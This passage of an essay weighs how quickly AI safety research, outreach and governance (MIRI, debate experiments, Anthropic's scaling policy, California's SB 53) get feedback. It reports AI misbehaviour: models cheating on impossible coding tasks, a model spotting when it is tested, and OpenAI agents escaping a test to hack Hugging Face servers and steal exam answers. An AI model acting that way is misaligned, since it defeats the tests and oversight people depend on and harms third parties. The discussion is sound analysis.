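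The favourable review was therefore relevant new information, but how much it should have counted depends partly on how Open Philanthropy found the reviewer. The foundation had previously been unable to find anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research. If one such expert in ten would have liked the work whatever its merits, someone who asked ten of them would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one who liked it. The foundation said that it would not generally make a comparable grant on the basis of one review, and that its advisers' opinions on balance still left it sceptical. But it thought there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

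In 2019, Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years to its general support for MIRI. The arguments for and against in its grant write-up had hardly changed since 2017. In 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750, bringing the total it had recommended over five years to about $14.6 million.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

By then MIRI was mainly working on a different line of research, which it had started in 2017. The aim was to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. MIRI kept most of this work private, so few outsiders could point out mistakes. At the end of 2019, it felt that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results.

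A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". Soares, then MIRI's executive director, meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main work. He said the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought powerful AI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment would be. He did not report any experiment or counterexample that had refuted the idea.

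Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the subject was so difficult or because the underlying theory was wrong. If the execution was bad, a better team should try again, but if the theory was wrong, everyone should drop it. Some of MIRI's staff left, others tried to rescue the project, and others looked for new approaches. After three years of work, MIRI knew the project had failed but not why, so it learned less than the engineer would learn from a failed experiment with a good comparison group.

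MIRI partly credited the pandemic for its change of mind. Many of its researchers had spent the year living and working together in quiet rural places, where they felt that feedback cycles were shorter and that they changed direction more readily. After the failure, MIRI remained quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals, and it expected that its next approach would not resemble the popular ones either.

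MIRI's next major change was to shift its focus away from research. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed broad public communication and policy change as the new top priority. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier AI research. It continued to support some technical work.

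Two surprises contributed to the change, which came about a decade after MIRI made technical research its main activity. GPT-4 and the model before it were more capable than some MIRI researchers had expected, which suggested that less time was left. And in 2023, policymakers and the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Both surprises came from outside alignment research, and neither showed that any of MIRI's theorems was false or irrelevant.

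MIRI, one of the oldest research groups in the field, decided that its research was too slow and turned to outreach, partly because people had visibly responded to outreach. That response was only a proxy, since people can take a warning seriously without doing anything that lowers the risk, but MIRI got it within months. This counts against the objection that movement building gets slower feedback than alignment research. It is unclear whether the change was a successful correction, because someone optimistic about current alignment methods could accept everything MIRI reported about its own project and still think MIRI was wrong to give up on the field.

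### Debate, from proposal to experiment

Some conceptual research does become testable. Carlsmith counts the original 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, as conceptual work. People may have to judge answers from future AI that they could not have worked out themselves, and debate is meant to help them. Two AI systems argue for different answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training rewards the winning system, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

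Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with an argument from complexity theory and a toy experiment. They trained a program to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, each trying to convince the program of a different digit, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. So a weak judge could benefit from evidence selected by rivals, but the players in this experiment could not use words to mislead the judge.

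Researchers then tested debate in ordinary language, at first with people as the debaters. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem in 2020. A dishonest debater could make a long argument with a mistake hidden in it, and an honest opponent might be sure the conclusion was wrong but unable to find the mistake. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people difficult questions about texts they had not read in full and showed them one written argument for each of two answers. The arguments did not make people more accurate.

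Longer debates worked better. In a study by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023), people who had read a text debated over several rounds, quoting from it. Judges who had not read the text chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate.

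Part of the judges' gain came from learning what was in the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak language models as judges of stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both sides had the same information. The second situation may be closer to the one that matters for safety, because a very capable system could reason better than its judge, not merely have read something the judge has not.

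A successful test with AI debaters came about six years after the debate proposal. Much of that delay was unavoidable, since no model in 2018 could have held such a debate. But people could have played the debaters from the start, and human debates were exposing problems by 2020.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. Carlsmith points out that such tests are harder to run in philosophy or futurism. He also doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they could listen to AI systems debate it. The experiments have shown that some kinds of debate help some judges, but not that debate would help a person supervise a system much cleverer than any human.

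### Can weaker systems supply the evidence?

In December 2022, Christiano discussed this kind of problem with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. Alfour argued that feedback on alignment research is hard to get because its central concepts, such as intelligence and alignment itself, are large and abstract. Without plenty of measurements, people are bad at agreeing about such concepts and at breaking them into smaller parts they can study. Alfour therefore expected researchers to miss the point at which AI systems began to work in a new way and existing safety methods stopped working. For example, a method that looks inside a model for its knowledge could fail once the model kept some of that knowledge in notes on the internet.

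Christiano disagreed that feedback had to be so scarce. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task, long before it became catastrophic. If deceptive models proved to be a real problem, he put the chance of studying them in advance at more than 50%. He also pointed out that a safety method usually depends on some assumption that researchers can check on weaker models. For example, if a method requires people to understand a model's internal workings, researchers can check whether they understand a harmless model's. If it requires that a model be unable to tell tests from real use, they can check whether current models can.

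Events since then have mostly supported Christiano on this point, though some results have been unwelcome. Researchers have measured how often models cheat on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model could often tell when it was being tested, which casts doubt on any method that assumes it can't.

The two men did not resolve a harder case. Alfour imagined a system that makes plans and a second system that helps people check them. With its help, people reliably judge plans that cover a day. Then the planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes something disastrous in the long run, and people approve it. Christiano asked why only the planner would have improved, since he expected both systems to learn from the same data, and whatever taught one to look further ahead should also teach the other. Experiments could show whether the second system keeps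 up as plans grow from a day to a month. For longer plans, researchers would have to assume the trend continues, and Alfour worried that it might not.

People corrected several of the mistakes in this history through argument, and quite quickly. They found the flaw in Armstrong's proposal and the gaps in MIRI's proof this way, and in both cases they agreed about what would count as a mistake. Experiments were more useful than argument in research on debate, because they showed that single written arguments failed to help judges in a setting where longer exchanges later succeeded. On whether agent foundations research would make AI safer, argument changed few minds despite twelve reviewers and 100 hours of study, and nobody had an experiment to offer. MIRI eventually stopped treating its research as the best way to reduce the risk, mostly because everyone else was making such fast progress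 in AI.

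## How long does AI governance work wait for an answer?

When MIRI made policy a priority in 2024, it moved further into AI governance, which covers the laws, company policies and agreements that control how people build and use AI. People in this field can see results such as a vote in a legislature, but more has to happen after a vote before the risk of catastrophe falls. Suppose the engineer gets a third offer, from a policy institute that wants her to write safety rules for AI companies. Someone with influence may read her idea, a government or company may then adopt it, companies may follow it, and the risk may fall. The delays below are rough estimates.

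| Result | Typical delay | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the idea | Days to months | Decision-makers know about it | Whether they will act |
| Someone adopts a rule | Months to years | Nobody with the power to block it did so | Whether the rule is any good and whether companies will obey it |
| Companies follow the rule | One year to several | Their conduct matches the text | Whether they would have done the same anyway |
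| Risk falls | Perhaps never known | That the work succeeded | |

### A company's promise to itself

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and pitch a new kind of company policy. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make AI developers work urgently on safeguards. A company would state in advance that training a model with certain abilities was unsafe without certain protections, which would give its staff a reason to build those protections in time.

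Anthropic published the first such policy that September. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

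Anthropic (2026) later explained how it had expected its policy to reduce risk. The policy would push Anthropic's staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and competitors would copy it. When a model reached a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protections that no company could provide alone.

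Adoption by other companies came soonest. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months. Anthropic's example may not be the only cause, since METR and Karnofsky had been pitching the same idea.

News about compliance took longer, arriving after thirteen months, when Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The change may have been sensible, but it would make a later record of on-time testing less impressive.

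In May 2025, twenty months after the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it built them because of the policy. That month it also amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision. Checking only whether Anthropic met its standard would not have revealed that the standard had become easier to meet.

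The plan to build agreement around thresholds mostly failed. Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A slow study of an AI model may give a valid answer about a model that people no longer use, whereas doctors were still prescribing the same drugs when the results of the arrhythmia trial came in.

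### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest standard of security for AI models was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the undefined upper levels to be easy to reach, but it thought that would undermine the spirit of the policy.

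Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations, because if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy also requires regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

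Anthropic can find out quickly whether it has met some of those goals. In February, it set a goal of finding ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with the outsiders' findings and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This is much faster than waiting for a policy to influence governments, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

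People drew different lessons from the rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He reports that Karnofsky, who advocated the change, now thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. GovAI, an AI governance research group, has a more mixed view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It considers honesty about constraints better than promises a company won't keep, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

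Both views fit the same history. The policy had some success if its purpose was to get better safeguards built, but if it was meant to stop a company from going ahead when that was dangerous, Anthropic changed the rule before the hardest test. Someone who counted the policy as a success in 2023 because a company had adopted it would have known very little about how that test would turn out.

### Anthropic meets its own threshold

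One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic can meet it if AI abilities advance by two years' worth of normal progress in one year, for reasons that plausibly include automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two years' progress in one would therefore be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

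The policy applies if Anthropic either observes this rate or expects it. Waiting to observe it could be dangerous, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is over. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing Anthropic made before selling shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred, which means Anthropic noticed too late even with full access to its own data.

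On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In August, it had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, although METR calculated that the company's private figures implied 1.97. A forecast can trigger safeguards sooner than a measurement can, but it is harder for outsiders to check. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

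Anthropic's listed plans for this threshold were mostly security research, record-keeping, testing and reporting. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic went further twenty days later, postponing the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

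These are real changes in behaviour, and a six-week delay gives up a significant part of the company's lead when competitors are only months behind. But it is unclear how much the policy contributed to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as voluntary steps towards a law he wants Congress to pass, following an essay he wrote in September. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) points out that the company was also facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community. The policy, the essay and the critics could each be given credit for the delay, much as five organisations could each claim credit for Alice.

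Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the company's record validates its strategy of a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because competitors want to match them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate" and that the company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by competing at the frontier. More companies copying Anthropic's practices would therefore not settle the dispute.

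### California tries twice

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and convened a group of experts. Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced that he was writing the group's recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it less than three months later, exactly a year after the veto.

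The experts therefore saw their ideas become law quite quickly, but anyone who had worked on both bills waited about twenty months and got a narrower law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the frameworks and reports. Companies only have to explain "whether and how" they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so a company could comply fully by accurately describing weak precautions.

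But the law bans false statements about catastrophic risks and about whether a company follows its own framework, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. This makes it riskier to break a promise quietly, although the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation would cost even the smallest of them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

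SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is little public evidence that it has changed what companies do. Several of the largest developers already had frameworks, so the existence of those documents is weak evidence of the law's effect. Companies must also send the state quarterly assessments of risk from internal use, which may have made them more careful, but outsiders can hardly tell. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests, and that the state will not start publishing its own report on incidents until 2027.

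The best-known incident to test SB 53, California's AI safety law, exposed a gap in it. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity exam. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill.

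This was useful feedback about the law, and it arrived within eight months. Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed the bill (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack is a more likely cause of this change in OpenAI's stated position than anything the law made the company do.

Supporters can reply that SB 53 was mainly meant to help governments learn. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues (2026), argues that a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early and may leave people exposed if it waits. The report describes SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws, and it calls on the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. On that view, a year is too soon to judge the law, but it is fair to ask whether the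 evidence is coming in. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of evidence lawmakers needed, but they didn't learn about it through SB 53.

### Why a clean record says so little

If every company obeyed SB 53 perfectly and no catastrophe happened for ten years, people still would not know how many catastrophes, if any, the law had prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year if the law is useless and 1% if it works. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82% (0.98¹⁰) if the law is useless and about 90% (0.99¹⁰) if it works. Someone who began with even odds that the law worked should raise that probability only to about 53%. It would take about 227 years without a catastrophe to reach odds of ten to one that the law works.

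Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone knows the risk would otherwise be 2%. But models and safeguards change every few months, and nobody can observe what would have happened in California without the law. Regulators could learn more from near misses, which are far more common than catastrophes. However, an increase in reports could mean that AI has become more dangerous or that companies have become more honest, and the number also depends on where lawmakers set the reporting threshold.

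### Is adoption better news than a job placement?

The engineer would wait about as long to see a rule adopted as to see a graduate get a first job. An organiser usually learns within six to eighteen months whether a graduate has found a job. SB 53 took almost nine months from proposal to signature, or about twenty months counting from the proposal of SB 1047, an earlier bill. In both cases, it takes a long time to learn what happens afterwards. Anthropic took over a year to review its own compliance, and an organiser may need two years or more to judge a graduate's work.

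She might still think a new law is much better evidence of success. It applies to several powerful companies at once, whereas a graduate may fill a post that someone equally good would have taken. Anyone can read the law and criticise its wording, and other governments may copy it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on frontier AI.

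However, a rule can pass because it requires little of the people who would otherwise block it. Imagine that a strong bill has a 10% chance of passing and would reduce risk by ten units, while a weak bill has a 60% chance and would reduce it by one. An institute that drafts ten strong bills can expect one to pass, reducing risk by ten units. If it drafts ten weak bills, it can expect six to pass, reducing risk by six units. Anyone who judges the institute by the number of laws passed will favour the weak bills. Counting job placements may similarly favour students who would have found jobs anyway.

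A weak law can lead to a stronger one, which would improve those figures. It can also do harm if legislators conclude they have dealt with the problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects. An employee who wrongly believes the law covers her might report a danger and lose her job, and she would have been safer without the law. Other states that follow California's model may also repeat its mistakes, so their copying it adds little reassurance.

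Organisers of a large course can also admit applicants at random and compare hundreds of careers, but lawmakers can't run a similar trial, because three states and a handful of companies are too few to detect a modest effect. So the adoption of a rule is better evidence of changed rules than a placement is, but it doesn't necessarily show that anyone is safer. The engineer would learn more if she wrote down, before a vote, what each company would have to stop doing or start paying for under her rule, then checked a year later whether they had done it. If a bill required nothing that the companies weren't already doing, she would know before it passed that its adoption would be almost no evidence about risk.

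## Is research still better disciplined than outreach?

Anyone can read a bill or a research paper and point out what it leaves out. The objector can still argue that research is better disciplined. Even if nobody knows whether either kind of work makes a catastrophe less likely, researchers publish claims that strangers can check, and people who run courses and campaigns mostly don't.

The argument holds up well for research that anyone can read and rerun, but less well for research that stays inside a company or a close group of friends. Even good checks are more likely to catch a false claim than a pointless one.

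### What a stranger can check

If the engineer publishes her detector with its code and test data, a stranger can run it on another model the next day without trusting her or sharing her views about AI. If the detector fails, he can post the result, and she will have trouble explaining it away. An unknown author challenged Goodfire's claim about neurons in this way within 18 days.

A course is much harder to repeat. Another organiser can copy the syllabus but will have different students and a different job market, so a worse result wouldn't show that the first organiser had exaggerated. The best evidence about a course, such as rejected applications and career histories, is also private. An organiser who protects her students' privacy may publish only totals, so outsiders see only the organisation's metrics, as Shah did in 2016.

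Some movement builders open their work to criticism. Animal Advocacy Careers registered its trials in advance, and MATS corrected its own figures. But none of the AI safety programmes that Thomas-Walters examined had published a comparison group, so outsiders could check little about what the programmes had changed.

Researchers don't always check one another either. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of good practice in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding alone. The test is also a little unfair, because a paper reporting a new result can hardly cite a replication of it,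 though an outside audit can happen before publication.

The possibility that someone will check a result probably does some good even if nobody does. An engineer will test her code more carefully if a rival might run it, though this incentive weakens once she learns that rivals rarely do.

### How often do two groups of reviewers agree?

Before publishing a paper, conferences and journals usually ask a few experts to review it. In 2021, the chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how much the outcome depends on which experts they ask. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. The chairs chose 10% of submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, which did not know about the duplication. The submitting authors knew, and the chairs told them to answer each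 set of reviews independently.

The two committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers analyzed, or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers by lottery at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it just over half the time (50.6%). An earlier version of the experiment, in 2014, gave similar results.

Acceptance is therefore informative but noisy. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected or that its authors withdrew. Many of the disagreements were minor. In a follow-up survey, the people who had overseen the reviews of disputed papers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. But sometimes one committee had found a serious fault that the other had missed, such as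 an incorrect proof. Proof checkers can now catch incorrect proofs but not badly designed experiments.

The committees agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If a few projects produce most of the progress in AI safety, reviewers may be much better at rejecting poor work than at recognising those projects.

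Some authors replied more fully to the reviewers who already liked their paper, which may have increased disagreement between the committees. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public review scores from another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees, and estimated that they would disagree on 20–25% of papers. It found no robust trend in disagreement, although submissions had grown about 24-fold. The method seems to understate disagreement somewhat. For the NeurIPS papers that were not withdrawn, it gave 21.9%, and the real figure was 26.6%.

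A fellowship could run the same experiment on its admissions by sending a tenth of its applications to two panels. The organisers would learn how much of their selection was luck, but not whether the panels were looking for the right qualities. The NeurIPS experiment has the same limit, since two committees that share a false assumption can agree and both be wrong.

### Critics with the same friends and funders

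Many AI safety researchers skip formal review. Transformer's December 2025 article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the field built its own training programmes, nonprofits and online forums outside the universities. Speed was a major reason. Marius Hobbhahn told the magazine that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Researchers can get detailed comments much sooner on LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum.

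But the critics tend to know one another. Many live in the same few cities and depend on a small circle of donors, so a researcher may hesitate to criticize a project that her own funder supports. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

AI companies also filter what their researchers publish, and outsiders can't check results that a company doesn't release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour.

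Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues go further in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), arguing that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority) have merged into one community. Its recruitment and research, they say, strengthen each other. They examined web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Their opening example is a student who joins a reading group, takes a job building language models, and then realises that the community that guided her career choices is also shaping what policymakers think about AI.

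If they are right, the objector has drawn too sharp a line between research and outreach, because movement builders help to choose the people who will later criticise the research. A course that teaches a mistaken assumption may teach it to both a paper's author and its reviewers. A theorem of the social scientist Scott Page shows why this matters. For any set of guesses at a number,

(error of the average guess)² = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

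Suppose the right answer is 20. If two people guess 10 and 30, each is wrong by 10, but their average is exactly right. If both guess 30, each is still wrong by 10, and so is their average. Under the formula, a dissenter can also make a group less accurate, because a wild guess can raise the average error by more than it raises the variance.

The *First Monday* study describes a culture and doesn't count its errors. Close contact may help people find some mistakes, because insiders understand the work. Ahmed is also an open critic of the field. The notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe the community as "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which reports interviews with 17 experts, found more division than outsiders might expect, which is evidence against the charge of groupthink.

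Insiders also led the correction on sparse autoencoders. But a simple linear probe beat the autoencoders, and Transformer reports that language-processing researchers complain about newcomers to interpretability who reinvent existing methods. More contact with those researchers might have prompted the comparison with linear probes sooner.

*An Alignment Journal*, a proposal for a new journal in the field, calls feedback on informally reviewed work "extremely uneven", with deep expert review often limited to the most popular work. It argues that paying for criticism would help, and proposes paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and publishing a reviewer's account of every accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. A trial at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, cost about $850 a paper. Even $3,000 a paper, which the proposal treats as reasonable, would add only 1.5 to 6% to the cost of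 producing a typical American research paper, which it estimates at $50,000 to $200,000.

### Leverage Research

A research group can also cut itself off from almost all criticism. Jeff Kaufman, who knew several founders of Leverage Research through meetups in Boston, thinks Leverage did this. Leverage began in 2011 and became best known for a psychology programme that tried to make people more capable by understanding how they think.

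Leverage had outside critics at first. It published a paper on Connection Theory, its account of the mind, and readers criticised the evidence in 2012 and 2014. One critic argued that the paper counted predictions as successes when most people would not have judged them correct. A Leverage employee replied that she was criticising an obsolete document, which Leverage had by then removed from its website. Staff lived and worked together in shared houses and published little. Kaufman thinks they came to feel that outsiders lacked the background to judge their work. The core project collapsed in 2019.

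Some former Leverage members believe they made deep discoveries about how people think. Kaufman read the Connection Theory paper and four later reports and found nothing to support this. He thinks the most likely explanation is that Leverage made no discoveries that deep and had given up its best outside check to move faster.

Leverage's staff read Kaufman's account before he published it in 2022 and pointed out errors, which he corrected, but they still rejected his conclusion. Former members say they chose to explore many subjects quickly instead of spending time explaining unusual methods to outsiders. One of them, the former head of operations, conceded that this might look like "unproductive delusion" from outside but said it was deliberate.

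Kaufman made a bet with Geoff Anders, Leverage's founder. If a paper based mainly on Leverage's pre-2019 research gets 100 citations from people who never worked there by October 2032, Kaufman will give $100 to a charity of Anders's choice. Otherwise, Anders will give $100 to a charity of Kaufman's choice. The bet runs for ten years, and citations measure influence, which a false theory can also have.

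Leverage was doing research, so research isn't always well disciplined. MIRI's private project also had few outside critics, but its own leaders abandoned it. A closed group can correct itself if the people inside are willing to admit failure, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are.

Kaufman concludes more generally that people without good feedback "very often do work that isn't useful but believe that it is". He says this was partly why he was pessimistic about AI safety work around 2015, and that he was still sceptical of much of it in 2022. He has a similar worry about movement building whose funders are inattentive. An objector therefore can't cite him to show that research is the safer choice.

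Kaufman also applies the claim to the replication crisis, in which many published results did not hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. He thinks the original researchers wrongly believed they had meaningful feedback. The example supports both sides, because the errors lasted for years despite peer review and public claims, but other researchers eventually exposed them by repeating the work. Kaufman's "very often" is a judgement from cases he knows, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in either kind of work.

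### Problems where progress is easy to show

Checks can also influence which problems people choose. In his December 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares most of the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He asks readers to imagine two newcomers on a training programme. One spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. The other works on debate, produces some small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Everyone can see his results, but it is hard to measure whether they make human survival more likely.

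A modest difference in the share of researchers who stay with a problem each year is enough to change a field. Suppose 100 newcomers split equally between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 50% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one continue. After three years, about six people are still working on the hard problem and 26 on the easy one, so the easy problem has four-fifths of the researchers even if it has no value.

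Wentworth adds that when researchers meet a hard problem with no obvious starting point, they turn to something easier and justify the choice afterwards. He blames the recruitment of ordinary science students through effective altruism clubs, because he thinks the core problems need roughly the ability of a "physics postdoc". On this account, movement builders have made the research worse by recruiting the wrong people.

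The selection effect is plausible, and an objector who values research for its visible results should worry about it. But Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, and he assumes in his post that they mostly aren't. His own example is open to dispute, because experiments on debate gave disappointing results as well as encouraging ones, so researchers were learning when the method failed. One reader who had left agent foundations replied that experiments involve more drudgery than theory, and that researchers turned to them because AI had changed.

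His remedy also needs a check that he doesn't provide. He reports that physicists tend to see ways into the hard problems immediately. They may be right, but a physicist could also misunderstand a problem and still feel she was making progress on it, and somebody would need a way to tell the difference.

### When a solved problem brings release closer

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, argues that solving a visible problem can do harm even when the solution works. Dai's November 2025 post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. Dai assumes that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a legible problem looks unsolved, but that they may release one whose problems they can't see. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the less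 legible ones. One of the less legible problems in Dai's list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, is whether AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes.

Suppose a company will release a powerful system once it has fixed a visible problem, which takes five years, and a hidden problem takes six years to fix. If extra researchers fix the visible problem in three years, the hidden one gets three years of work before release instead of five. But if competition would have made the company release the system after three years anyway, the extra researchers have removed one of two dangers without making the release any earlier.

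The argument therefore depends on whether leaders really wait. Several readers doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident, in which the company's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages. Anthropic's decision to pause general releases until it had better misuse filters fits Dai's assumption better, because anyone who improved those filters would have brought the releases closer. Leaders seem to wait for some visible problems and not for others, so the effect may be positive for some projects and negative for others.

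Dai also considers a version of Christiano's defence of work on human feedback, that people may have to solve visible problems before they can learn to solve hidden ones. Dai questions how much one depends on the other and asks whether even less visible problems would be safer to work on. In a comment, Wentworth was more worried that progress on visible problems makes the hidden ones worse, and gave training on human feedback as his main example.

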